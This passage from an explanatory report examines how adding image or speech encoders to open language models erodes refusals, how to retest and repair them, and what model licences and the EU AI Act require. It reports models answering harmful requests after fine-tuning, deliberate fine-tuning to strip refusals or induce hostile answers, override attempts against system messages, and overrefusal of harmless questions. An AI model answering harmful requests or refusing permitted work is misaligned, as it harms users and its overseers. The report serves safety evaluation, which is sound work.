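Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to what each encoder and adapter passes on. The adapter in Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output and discards much of the detail about the voice. Choosing recordings by sound therefore failed to find the damaging ones, and the harmful-response rate fell. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output of its Whisper encoder to the backbone almost unchanged, so similarity in sound still matters. Kimi-Audio uses two encoders, one of which reduces speech to a limited set of codes that preserve the content better than the speaker's voice.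 In that model, choosing recordings by similarity in meaning did the most damage.

The explanation fits the table, but the table includes only one model of each design, and all three use encoders from the Whisper family. For Audio Flamingo 3, the two most damaging selections differ by about one point. A single text-to-speech system also generated every harmful test request, so "close in sound" may partly mean "similar to that synthetic voice".

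A second experiment supports the idea that the path into the backbone matters. Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the recordings closest in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 2.12% of spoken requests after training on the text, compared with 20.19% after training on the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, with 16.35% after text and 9.42% after audio. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's compressing adapter puts speech far from the region where the backbone learned to refuse, so training on text does not change how the model handles speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text overlap more, so training on either one disrupts both.

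### Recognising harm without refusing

The researchers compared hidden states in the backbone to see what the training had changed. At each layer, they took the original model's average hidden state for spoken requests it refused, subtracted the average for those it answered, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a refusal direction r, and the product h · r measures how strongly a hidden state h points towards refusal.

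In the original models, this value rises sharply in layers 20 to 26 of 28. After audio training, most of the rise disappeared. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter of the data, and to 8 after training on three quarters. Training on transcripts of the closest quarter left it almost unchanged. The frozen encoder produced the same output for each recording as before. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful content but have stopped refusing it.

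The loss of the late-layer signal is well documented for Audio Flamingo 3. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the subtraction is based on a single example. The claim that detection survives is less certain for both models, because a frozen encoder guarantees that the backbone receives the same information but not that it still classifies that information as harmful.

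One of the two defences provides better evidence. It puts a short written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests at the start of the prompt. On AdvBench, the rate fell from 65.58% to 0% in a badly affected version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The models could evidently still refuse, but the test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

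The other defence is to train on the recordings farthest from harmful requests. This worked consistently for Audio Flamingo 3, which ended up with lower rates than before training. For Kimi-Audio, choosing recordings by meaning kept the AdvBench rate below its starting point, but choosing them by sound once let it rise to 21.54%. The defence failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose from 0.19% to as much as 10.77%. The written instruction worked on all three models, but it is not part of the weights, so a deployer can leave it out even if the integrator recommends it.

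### Why repairs made for text transfer poorly

Training on existing safety data converted from text to speech does not reliably repair refusals. Yang and colleagues tried it on three Qwen models, using 1,400 questions and safe answers. The rate of harmful answers to spoken requests fell in the two older models but rose from 10% to 34% in Qwen2.5-Omni. For typed requests, the rate rose in all three models, from 10.93% to 36.11% in Qwen2-Audio. The researchers blame the lack of safety data made for audio models, since converted text data does not cover all the ways of combining speech and typing.

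Steering, a defence that adds a fixed direction to the hidden states while the model runs, can also increase harmful answers. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated steering directions from spoken requests using two methods developed for text. Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 51.6% without any defence to 84% with one method and 90.8% with the other.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the model represents the two kinds of input. In their plots, typed harmful and harmless requests overlap in the early layers and separate later, whereas spoken ones are separate from the start, with no usable path between them. This is hard to reconcile with the first study by Yang and colleagues, whose plots of Qwen2-Audio show spoken harmful and harmless questions lying closer together than typed ones. One of the methods may also have failed for a simpler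 reason. Its direction runs from harmful to harmless requests, so adding it may just make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. The other method's direction runs from answered to refused requests and should have helped, so the failure is real even if its cause is unclear.

Defensive prompts make models refuse more harmful questions, but also more harmless ones. Lin and colleagues tested two prompts that other researchers had designed for image models. They paired each harmful question with a harmless one in similar words, such as how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. Without a defensive prompt, Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the harmless ones. The first prompt raised these figures to 75.6% and 36%, and the second to 90% and 63.6%. On a general audio benchmark, refusals stayed below 3% in every case, so an ordinary usefulness test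 would not have revealed the extra refusals of harmless questions. The instruction that Roh and colleagues used may have a similar effect.

### Two repairs made for audio

The method that Lin and colleagues propose, presented at ICML in 2026 as *SARSteer*, takes its direction from text while leaving the recording alone. They run harmful spoken requests with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" and subtract the average hidden states, which gives a refusal vector v. They then find the ten directions along which harmless requests vary most, collect them in a matrix U, and remove that part of v:

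v* = v − UUᵀv

Adding a small multiple of v* to the hidden states pushes the model towards refusal, with less effect on harmless requests.

With Lin and colleagues' method, Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, and Kimi-Audio's fell from 15.6% to 10%. Scores for general audio chat barely changed. Lin and colleagues account for refusals of harmless questions with a balanced rate, the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. For Qwen2-Audio, this rate rose from 70.2% to 79.95%. That is a better trade-off than either prompt achieved, but it could still mean the model refuses up to 40% of harmless questions. Like Liu and colleagues' correction for images, Lin and colleagues' method is not part of the published weights.

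Yang and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) changed the weights instead, so the repair stays with the published model. They used 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless rewrites of them. From the hidden states, they calculated a vector s that makes a reply more likely to begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then trained the backbone with LoRA to shift its final hidden state from h to h + s for harmful questions and to h − s for harmless ones, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. Training took about 35 minutes on two GPUs.

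| Model | Harmful responses to speech, before | After | Harmless questions refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.65% | 7.54% | 1.14% | 2.51% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.11% | 5.94% | 1.31% | 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10% | 2.06% | 1.66% | 2.17% |

Refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.88 percentage points on average, and harmful answers to typed requests also fell. The main drawback was that Qwen-Audio's score for spoken conversation dropped from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10. Yang and colleagues tested only Qwen models and only plain requests, so the repair may not stop deliberate attacks.

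These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two methods. Before any repair, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of harmless questions, while Yang and colleagues found 1.31%. Both teams rewrote harmful questions from the same collection, but they used different language models and synthetic voices. An integrator who quotes a refusal rate for speech needs to publish the test too.

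### Speech adapters that can be switched off

Another approach is to keep the original text model and switch on altered weights only for audio. IBM did this with Granite Speech 3.3, a model for transcribing and translating speech (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025, *Granite-speech*). IBM attached a speech encoder to its own instruction-tuned Granite model and trained an adapter and a LoRA. All three are active when a prompt contains a recording. For text-only prompts, the LoRA is off and the original Granite model answers, so IBM's earlier text tests still apply, as they would with a permanently frozen backbone.

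The design also gives some protection to refusals of spoken questions, because each question takes two calls. The first transcribes the recording with the LoRA on, and the second sends the transcript to the original model with the LoRA off. The model that writes the answer therefore receives only text, the kind of input on which it learned to refuse. Ultravox instead feeds speech vectors straight into its frozen backbone.

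Transcripts can still differ from the text in the original safety tests. The larger Granite model got 1.5% of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings but 26.1% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The second call also omits anything that only the voice conveys, such as distress.

IBM's safety test does not fully support Saon and colleagues' conclusion that the speech interface preserves the text model's refusals. The researchers paired harmful typed instructions with faint noise, and then with ordinary speech. The model repeated each instruction word for word and transcribed any speech, without carrying the instruction out. But repeating an instruction is not refusing it, and IBM had trained the LoRA only to transcribe and translate, which explains the behaviour just as well as preserved refusals would. The researchers give no rates and report no test with harmful requests spoken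 aloud.

The protection also depends on whoever runs the model. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library switches the LoRA on and off automatically. Users of vLLM, another common program for running models, have to do it themselves. IBM's *Granite-speech-3.3-2b* (2025), the model card for the smaller version, tells them to request the LoRA for audio and leave it out for text. A deployer who leaves the LoRA on for text sends typed questions through weights that the text tests never covered.

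IBM's newer speech model is no longer built on an aligned text model. IBM started the version released in April 2026 from a base model checkpoint instead of an instruction-tuned one, according to its card, *Granite-Speech-4.1-2B*. In a sister version, which zeromodels' *granite_speech_4_1_2b_plus* offers in converted form, the LoRA is merged into the weights and cannot be switched off. For safety, IBM relies on the model's narrow purpose, since the model ignores unfamiliar prompts and transcribes the recording. IBM also recommends running it alongside Granite Guardian, a separate model that flags risky prompts and answers. A deployer who upgrades from version 3.3 and wants spoken questions answered would have to supply its own text model for the second call, and the refusals would then depend on that model.

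## What a safety retest has to cover

Safety testing of AI models still lacks common standards, as Vanschoren (2025) noted in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service. An integrator therefore has to design its own retest. The failures found in image and speech models are a good guide to what it should contain.

### Four sets of tests

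B, the integrator, first has to fix the configuration: the weights, the sampling settings, any standing instruction at the start of the prompt, and whether a LoRA is on or off. Refusals can change with each of these, so the results apply only to the configuration that B tested. B then needs four sets of tests:

1. Harmful requests as text. B sends the same requests to the original backbone and to the combined model, with no image or recording attached. The difference shows how much the training weakened refusals. If A, the base developer, has not published its test questions, B can run a public set on both models.
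2. The same requests through the new input. For an image model, B types each request next to a blank picture, types it next to an ordinary picture, and writes it inside a picture. For a speech model, B has the request spoken aloud, and also types it while attaching silence or noise.
3. Combinations that are harmful only together. B pairs neutral questions with pictures that make them dangerous, like the question about crossing the road and the red light. In speech, the words may be harmless while the voice conveys distress.
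4. Harmless requests. B puts these through every input, including some that sound dangerous, and counts how many the model refuses.

The questions have to be hard enough to reveal a change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on an older and a newer set of harmful requests. On the older set, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category. On the newer set, which uses longer and less straightforward conversations, it did so only 69.2% of the time for non-violent illegal activity. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the older set because its recent models score too close to the maximum. A model with moderately weakened refusals might still do well on such a test.

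D, the deployer, has to repeat at least part of the retest with its own standing instruction, because B cannot know what that instruction will be. D also cannot assume that the model will follow the instruction. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b followed the system message 78% of the time when a user's message tried to override it, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

### Results that carry over

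A's text results carry over if the backbone is frozen and the settings and standing instruction stay the same. B can publish only the adapter, which makes it easy to verify that the backbone is unchanged. Ultravox trained only the adapter for version 0.4 of its speech model, according to FriendliAI's *ultravox v0 4*, a copy of the model card. The upload note for the larger variant, *ultravox-v0_4-llama-3_1-70b*, reads "pushing the projector weights only", so the backbone has to come from Meta's original release. A short check on text is still worthwhile because the software that runs the combined model may format prompts differently.

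If B adds a LoRA, A's text results apply only to prompts that run with the LoRA off, so B has to rerun the text tests with it on. If B merges the LoRA into the weights or fully fine-tunes the backbone, A's results are useful only as a baseline.

In all three designs, B itself has to test prompts that include images or sound. It has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the backbone, the encoder or the adapter, because even closely related models can respond to a picture in opposite ways.

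### Image tests that the text gives away

A safety test that includes images may not measure whether a model takes them into account. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (ACL 2025) checked four existing image tests for this problem. They gave each pair of text and image to a safety classifier, a version of Llama Guard that accepts images, and then gave it the text alone. If the classifier labels both "unsafe", the image adds nothing a model would need to refuse. In one such pair, the text asks how to create fake identification and the image shows the same thing.

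The classifier flagged 54.8% of the pairs in a test called SafeBench, and 54.4% were also unsafe on the text alone. The gap was less than one percentage point in all four tests. A classifier that made little use of the pictures would produce the same result, so the small gap is weak evidence by itself.

Hu and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They used text alone to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, and compared it with versions trained on pictures and text together. They tested the models on three older benchmarks and their own new one, VLSBench. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

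| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.07 | 50.61 | 25.32 | 6.60 |
| Fine-tuning, text only | 95.75 | 96.40 | 99.64 | 13.99 |
| Fine-tuning, pictures and text | 81.93 | 99.20 | 95.95 | 21.26 |
| DPO, pictures and text | 97.14 | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.01 |

VLSBench shows that text-only training barely helped when the danger was visible only in the picture, although it appeared to solve the problem on older tests. The new test has 2,241 pairs of pictures and harmless-sounding questions. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions so that the text no longer revealed the danger, an image generator produced many of the pictures, and the researchers reviewed the final pairs by hand. In one pair, the question asks for the optimal amount to use "for fast results with this equipment", and the picture shows drugs and syringes.

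The very low scores on VLSBench may overstate the danger. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as safe only if the model refused or gave a warning, so a harmless answer could still count as unsafe. However, GPT-4o judged all the forms of training the same way, and training with pictures did better than text-only training, by a margin that varied between models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, text-only training raised the share of safe answers from 13.77% to 67.42%, and training with pictures raised it to 78.39%.

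B can run the same check on its own test set by removing each picture and asking whether the request is still harmful. If it is, the pair belongs with the requests sent through the new input, and B needs other pairs to test combinations. B may have to write those pairs itself, because Hu and colleagues give VLSBench only to authorised researchers.

### Damage that text tests miss

Text tests can miss nearly all the damage done by training on images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately trained Google's Gemma3-4B, which already accepts images, to behave badly. They used LoRA to train it on 1,500 pictures of faces, with questions that invite racial stereotypes and answers that supply them.

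They then asked the model unrelated questions, 150 as text and 250 about everyday photographs. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning how harmful or hostile it was, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score was 70.71 for questions with photographs and 41.19 for text. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of answers that were harmful. With the smallest LoRA, the score was 39.12 with photographs but only 1.19 for text, about the same as before training, so a text-only retest would have missed the problem.

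The size of the gap is less certain. The text and image questions were different, which may explain some of it. Every harmful training example included a picture, so it is unsurprising that pictures brought out the behaviour more strongly. Gulati and Raval also report the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a separate experiment with a larger LoRA and 10% harmful data, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

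An ordinary integrator does not train on racist answers, and the study does not predict how much damage the standard recipe would do. But it shows that a model can have normal text results despite serious damage on images. The reverse can also happen. Lee and colleagues made a model safe on images but not on text.

### Refusals of harmless questions

A retest with only harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *When Safety Overrides Vision* measures how far a cautious instruction can push a model toward refusing everything. The researchers asked three models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three standard image tests. They asked each question twice with the same picture, once normally and once with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not visible.

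| Model | Declined, normal instruction | Declined, cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 28–56% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 4–7% | 36–44% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% | 3–13% |

The ranges cover the three tests. These refusals came from the cautious instruction, not from attaching an encoder. This matters for a retest because adding such an instruction is also the easiest fix for an integrator or deployer who finds too many harmful answers.

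Some of the refusals prevented wrong answers. The researchers suppressed the direction in Qwen3-VL's hidden states that corresponds to declining, while keeping the cautious instruction. On general questions about photographs, refusals fell from 32% to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%. About half of the answers the model had withheld on POPE would have been wrong. B should therefore record correct, wrong and declined answers separately for harmless questions.

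### A worked example

Suppose B sends its combined model 200 harmful requests as typed text, then the same 200 written inside pictures. The model gives harmful answers to 2 of the typed requests (1%) and 30 of those in pictures (15%).

The 200 requests are only a sample of what users might ask, so each rate needs a confidence interval. The usual textbook formula works badly for small counts and would give the first rate an impossible lower limit of −0.4%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For x harmful answers to n requests, with p = x/n, it is

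[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Input | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Written in a picture | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The text result supports the claim that the model answers fewer than about 4% of typed requests like these, but it does not establish that the model refuses as reliably as the original backbone. If the original backbone had given no harmful answers to the 200 requests, its interval would still reach 1.9%, and the difference between 0 and 2 harmful answers could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 2%, B would need about 2,300 requests per model if it used a separate sample for each.

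The image result is much stronger evidence of a problem. The true rate is probably above 10%, and since B used the same requests in both tests, at least 28 of them got a harmful answer only when they were in a picture. The cause is still unclear. Adding any picture might weaken the model's refusals, or the model might fail to recognise a harmful request that it has to read from an image. Typing the requests next to a blank picture would help B distinguish between these explanations. Combining the two tests into one rate of 8% would hide the problem, because that rate is too low for images and too high for typed requests.

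The intervals account only for chance in the choice of requests, not for mistakes by the judge, and they assume that the 200 requests are typical. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of refusals would produce about two false alarms in 200, as many as the total number of harmful answers reported for text, so B should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. The overall rates are also weak evidence about any single topic. If 20 of the requests concern weapons and none gets a harmful answer, the true rate for weapons could still be as high as 16%. Testing with plain requests also reveals little about how the model handles deliberate attacks, as Gemini's results on speech attacks showed.

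### What integrators publish

Developers of combined models publish little of this information. The table covers six models whose developers attached an encoder to another organisation's open model.

| Model | Backbone | New input | What the developer reports about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision-gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Images | No refusal results; a coding score and a note that text ability is preserved |
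| InternVL 3.5, 20B | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Images | No refusal test among the 29 benchmarks in the main comparison |
| Ultravox 0.7 | GLM 4.6 (Z.ai) | Speech | One overall score from a mixed voice benchmark; no separate refusal score |
| Ultravox 0.5, 70B | Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Speech | A statement that this version had no preference tuning |
| MERaLiON-2 | Gemma 2 (Google) | Speech and other sound | A warning that the model has not been specifically aligned for safety |
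| MERaLiON-3-10B | Gemma 2 (Google) | Speech and other sound | The same warning |

None of these entries is a harmful-response rate for any input, whether from the developer or an outside tester. Six models are too few to represent the field, and a developer may run tests without publishing them. Still, a business choosing among these models would find far more in their documentation about their abilities than about their refusals. For example, A*STAR highlights MERaLiON-2's ability to recognize speech, translate, understand background sounds and recognize emotion, according to *MLX Port for Apple Silicon*.

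The warnings are useful but give a deployer no figures to start from. A*STAR also includes its warning in the licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *meralion pl 2025.LICENSE*. The Ultravox statement is easier to misread. Meta had used human feedback to tune Llama 3.3 for safety, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3 3 70b instruct*, but the model it tuned takes only text as input.

IBM did publish a limited safety test for Granite Speech, but it had built that model on its own backbone.

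### What base developers test before release

Base developers usually test only the version they release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider this a key flaw because attackers can retrain an open model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers tried to measure the worst an attacker could do by retraining the larger gpt-oss model.

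OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to 0%. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and added specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises with access to a terminal. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The resulting models generally scored below the company's closed model o3, which was below its threshold for high risk in both areas.

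Wallace and colleagues did not add an image or audio encoder. They list small training sets, simple tools and noisy scores as limitations, but do not mention new kinds of input. One of OpenAI's standard biology tests has questions about virology experiments that use text and pictures, but the company ran text-only versions for gpt-oss. OpenAI also noted that the model's text-only design limits its use in visual laboratory work. An image encoder would remove at least part of that limit, and InternVL published a version of gpt-oss-20b with one in the same month. OpenAI's biology results do not cover a version of the model that can examine images, such as a photograph of a failed experiment.

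The results are more useful to an integrator for text questions about biology and hacking. The tested model had already lost nearly all its refusals, so attaching an encoder could hardly weaken them further. But the results cover only severe harm, and they measure what the model can do, not how often an ordinary image model built on gpt-oss would help with fraud or encourage self-harm. OpenAI wrote that tests of open models should ideally reflect the range of ways others can modify them, and attaching an encoder is a common modification.

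### What a retest costs

Vanschoren says the cost of extensive safety testing is a significant barrier, without giving amounts, and recommends cheap tests for all general-purpose models and expensive ones only for the most capable models or those meant for high-risk uses. Sharing test infrastructure would also reduce the cost. Free tools already exist, such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, which covers 12 kinds of hazard.

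By a rough calculation, a basic retest needs little computing. Suppose B tests 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in four forms: typed alone, typed with a blank picture, typed with an ordinary picture, and written in a picture. Adding 200 combination pairs brings the total to 1,800 prompts. If B collects three answers to each prompt, plus three from the original backbone to each of the 400 typed requests, it has 6,600 answers. At an average of 500 tokens per answer and 1,000 tokens per second across parallel requests, generating them takes about 55 minutes. Running a classifier over the answers takes more time, and larger models are slower, but OpenAI designed even gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

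People's time costs more. Checking a tenth of the answers by hand, at a minute each, would take 11 hours. Writing good combination pairs takes longer, and Hu and colleagues call their use of GPT models for this work expensive. A basic retest might therefore take a small integrator a few days and a modest computing bill. Testing what a determined attacker could do with the combined model, as OpenAI did for text, would require specialist data and far more computing.

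## What open-model licences require of those who modify a model

None of the widely used open-model licences requires B, the integrator, to retest a model after attaching an encoder. They all allow the attachment and leave B with most of the risk. A few clauses are relevant to weakened refusals, but whether they apply to B depends on the backbone B uses and its release date.

### Which licence covers which model

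A licence sets the terms on which A, the base developer, lets others copy and change its weights. Several large developers used to write their own licences, but some switched to standard software licences in 2026. In April, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma model under Apache 2.0. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), says developers can build on the model without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta chose the same licence in August for its multimodal model Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). OpenAI had already used it for gpt-oss. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash uses the shorter MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page *GLM-5.3 Flash*.

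Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to earlier Gemma models, such as Gemma 2, on which A*STAR built MERaLiON. Llama models remain under Meta's own licences. The latest, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), has nearly the same clauses as the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

Some developers use a responsible-AI licence, which allows free use and modification but bans a list of uses. BigCode, an open research project, wrote one called OpenRAIL-M for its code-writing model StarCoder.

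| Clause | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | BigCode OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty from A | None | None | None | None |
| Damages A excludes | Direct and indirect | Lost profits and indirect | Direct and indirect | Direct and indirect |
| Use restrictions B must pass on | None | Yes, with a copy of the licence | Yes, as an enforceable term | Yes, the same or similar ones |
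| Notice of changes | In each changed file | None | In each changed file | Documentation of the changes |
| Naming | No right to A's trademarks | "Built with Llama"; in some cases a name starting with "Llama" | No right to Google's trademarks | No right to A's trademarks |
| B covers claims against A | Only if B offers its own warranty | Yes | No | Only if B offers its own warranty |
| Duty to test | None | None | None | None |

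The MIT licence is simpler than all of these. B has to keep the copyright and permission notice, and A gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The four licences in the table share a nearly identical sentence that makes the recipient "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" the model. It comes from Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published for ordinary software in 2004. The sentence allocates risk but doesn't impose a duty to test. If B publishes the combined model untested, B breaks no promise to A, but makes it harder to argue later that A should have checked. If B publishes under similar terms, D, the deployer, is in the same position towards B. These disclaimers don't bind an injured person who never accepted the licence, and product liability law limits them further.

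Meta's licence also requires B to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from B's use or distribution of the model. If a user harmed by B's image model sued Meta, Meta could ask B to pay. The requirement applies equally to large companies and hobbyists. It gives B a financial reason to test the model but doesn't oblige B to do so.

D learns very little about safety from the notices. The Apache and Gemma terms require B to mark the files it changed, but not to describe what the changes do. If B keeps the backbone frozen, it may have no changed files to mark.

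### Clauses about weakened safeguards

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, requires B to disclose any "known dangers" of its AI system to end users. If a retest shows that the model often answers harmful requests written in pictures, as in the worked example, B must disclose this. If B had never run the test, it could say it knew of no danger, so the clause gives B a reason not to test. Published research on lost refusals weakens that excuse, but it does not show how often B's own model answers such requests.

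The same policy bans intentionally removing or circumventing safety measures. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* similarly bans attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. Someone who attached an encoder to get past a model's refusals would probably breach both policies. An integrator who attaches one so that the model can process photographs is not trying to remove refusals, even if the training weakens them. Meta also forbids enabling functions that it has disabled, but it did not disable image input in its text-only Llama models, which never had it.

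NVIDIA's Open Model License, last modified in October 2025, has a stricter clause that applies regardless of intent. B's rights end automatically if B makes a safety guardrail in the model less effective without providing a substantially similar one suited to B's use. An earlier version made no exception for replacements.

It is debatable whether this clause covers learnt refusals. It lists guardrails alongside encryption, digital rights management and authentication, which suggests separate technical controls. But it covers guardrails "contained in the Model", and the licence defines the model to include its learnt weights, where the refusals are. If the clause does cover refusals, B could lose its licence without knowing, and would have to compare the combined model with the original backbone to find out. This clause comes closest to requiring a retest, but it is not in the newer Open Model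 Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April.

The documentation clause in BigCode's licence could lead to a retest. B must publish documentation "of the same or better quality" describing its changes. In its FAQ, BigCode says the modified model's card needs the same sections as the original card, with equally accurate information. B would therefore need to run tests if A's card reported refusal rates, but would not have to report them if A had not. However, the FAQ is not part of the licence, which only mentions documenting the changes.

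Meta advises developers to carry out safety testing for their own application before deploying it, but this advice is in the Llama 4 model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, and not in the licence. Meta tested the model's image understanding with up to five input images, and it recommends additional testing for more than five in the copy of the card on NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*. The Llama licence incorporates the acceptable use policy by reference but treats Meta's documentation as part of the licensed material, so ignoring the card's advice is not in itself a breach. In a negligence case, the advice might help to show what a careful developer would have done.

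### Publishing an adapter without the backbone

If B publishes the encoder and adapter without the backbone, whether A's licence covers those files depends on its definition of a derivative.

Apache 2.0 probably does not treat an adapter in its own file as a derivative work. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* defines derivative works as works based on the original, but excludes those that "remain separable from" it or merely link to its interfaces. The adapter is useless without the backbone, but the test is whether the two are separable. A LoRA in its own file is arguably separable too, until B merges it into the weights and distributes a changed copy. This classification has little practical effect, because Apache's conditions mainly concern copies of the licence and notices.

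BigCode's broader definition covers all changes to the model and any other model created "by transfer of patterns" of its weights, parameters, activations or output. Because B trains the adapter to work with the backbone, the adapter arguably contains some of the backbone's patterns. BigCode's FAQ also lists "using adaptors" as a modification, but the phrase appears among methods for updating a model, such as fine-tuning, so it probably refers to additions like LoRA rather than a connector to an encoder.

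Google's definition for older Gemma models includes a similar phrase about transferring patterns, but it applies only where the aim is to make another model perform similarly to Gemma. An adapter that converts image vectors doesn't do that. But the definition also includes "works based on Gemma", with no exception for separable works, so it could cover an adapter trained for one particular Gemma model.

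Meta does not define "derivative works", but in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* it applies the term to products that are built on or incorporate Llama. The combined model clearly qualifies, but an adapter file alone contains no part of Llama. The naming rule may still apply to the adapter. Anyone who uses Llama to create or train an AI model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name, and B used Llama to train the adapter. Meta's example is a model trained on text that Llama generated, so the company may not have had adapters in mind.

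The definition has limited effect on use restrictions, because anyone who runs the combined model also needs the backbone. If B publishes only an adapter for Gemma 2, D downloads Gemma 2 separately and accepts Google's terms directly. If B publishes the whole model, B must pass the restrictions on to D. The same applies if B keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model as a hosted service, because Google counts that as distribution.

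### An encoder under a different licence

The encoder's licence still applies after the encoder is attached to a language model, so whoever combines the two must comply with both licences. If the language model is under Apache 2.0 but the encoder is licensed only for non-commercial research, anyone who wants to use the combined model in a commercial product needs permission from the encoder's developer. If the encoder is under Apache 2.0 and the language model is Gemma 2, whoever combines them still has to pass on Google's restrictions.

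Some licences may be incompatible. B may add its own terms to a Gemma derivative only if they do not conflict with Google's, which restrict how the model may be used. If the encoder's licence required the combined model to be free of use restrictions, B could not lawfully distribute the encoder and the Gemma derivative as one model.

A single model can be covered by more than one licence. For Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA lists its own Open Model Agreement for use of the model and Apache 2.0 for the base model. D therefore has to check the licence of each component as well as the one on B's download page.

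### Meta's restriction on EU developers

Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 grants no rights to the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta kept this restriction for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so an EU-based B has no licence to build on either.

Despite the restriction, EU end users may use products that contain the models, and a company based outside the EU may sell such products there. According to Meta, that company's developers in an EU office may also work on the models, but its EU-based affiliates may not.

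The restriction applies to the multimodal models that Meta releases and does not mention combinations that others make from Meta's text models. A French company may therefore attach another organisation's encoder to the text-only Llama 3.3, even though nobody has tested that combination, but may not build on Meta's own image model, Llama 3.2-Vision, which kept its text refusals. Muse Glimmer avoids this problem because its licence, Apache 2.0, has no regional restriction.

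### The AI Act's open-source exemption

A's choice of licence also affects what it must document under the EU AI Act. The Act puts three relevant duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its category for models that can perform a wide range of tasks:

- They must keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request.
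- They must provide information to businesses that want to build AI systems on the model.
- Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). Either way, A must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

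To qualify, A must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. A may charge for optional support but not for the model itself, and it does not qualify if it offers the model only through its own website with paid access or advertisements.

Apache 2.0 and MIT meet the licence conditions. Meta's Llama 4 licence does not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and the Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta's refusal to license the models to EU companies probably also disqualifies it, since the Commission requires access without unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use also fail.

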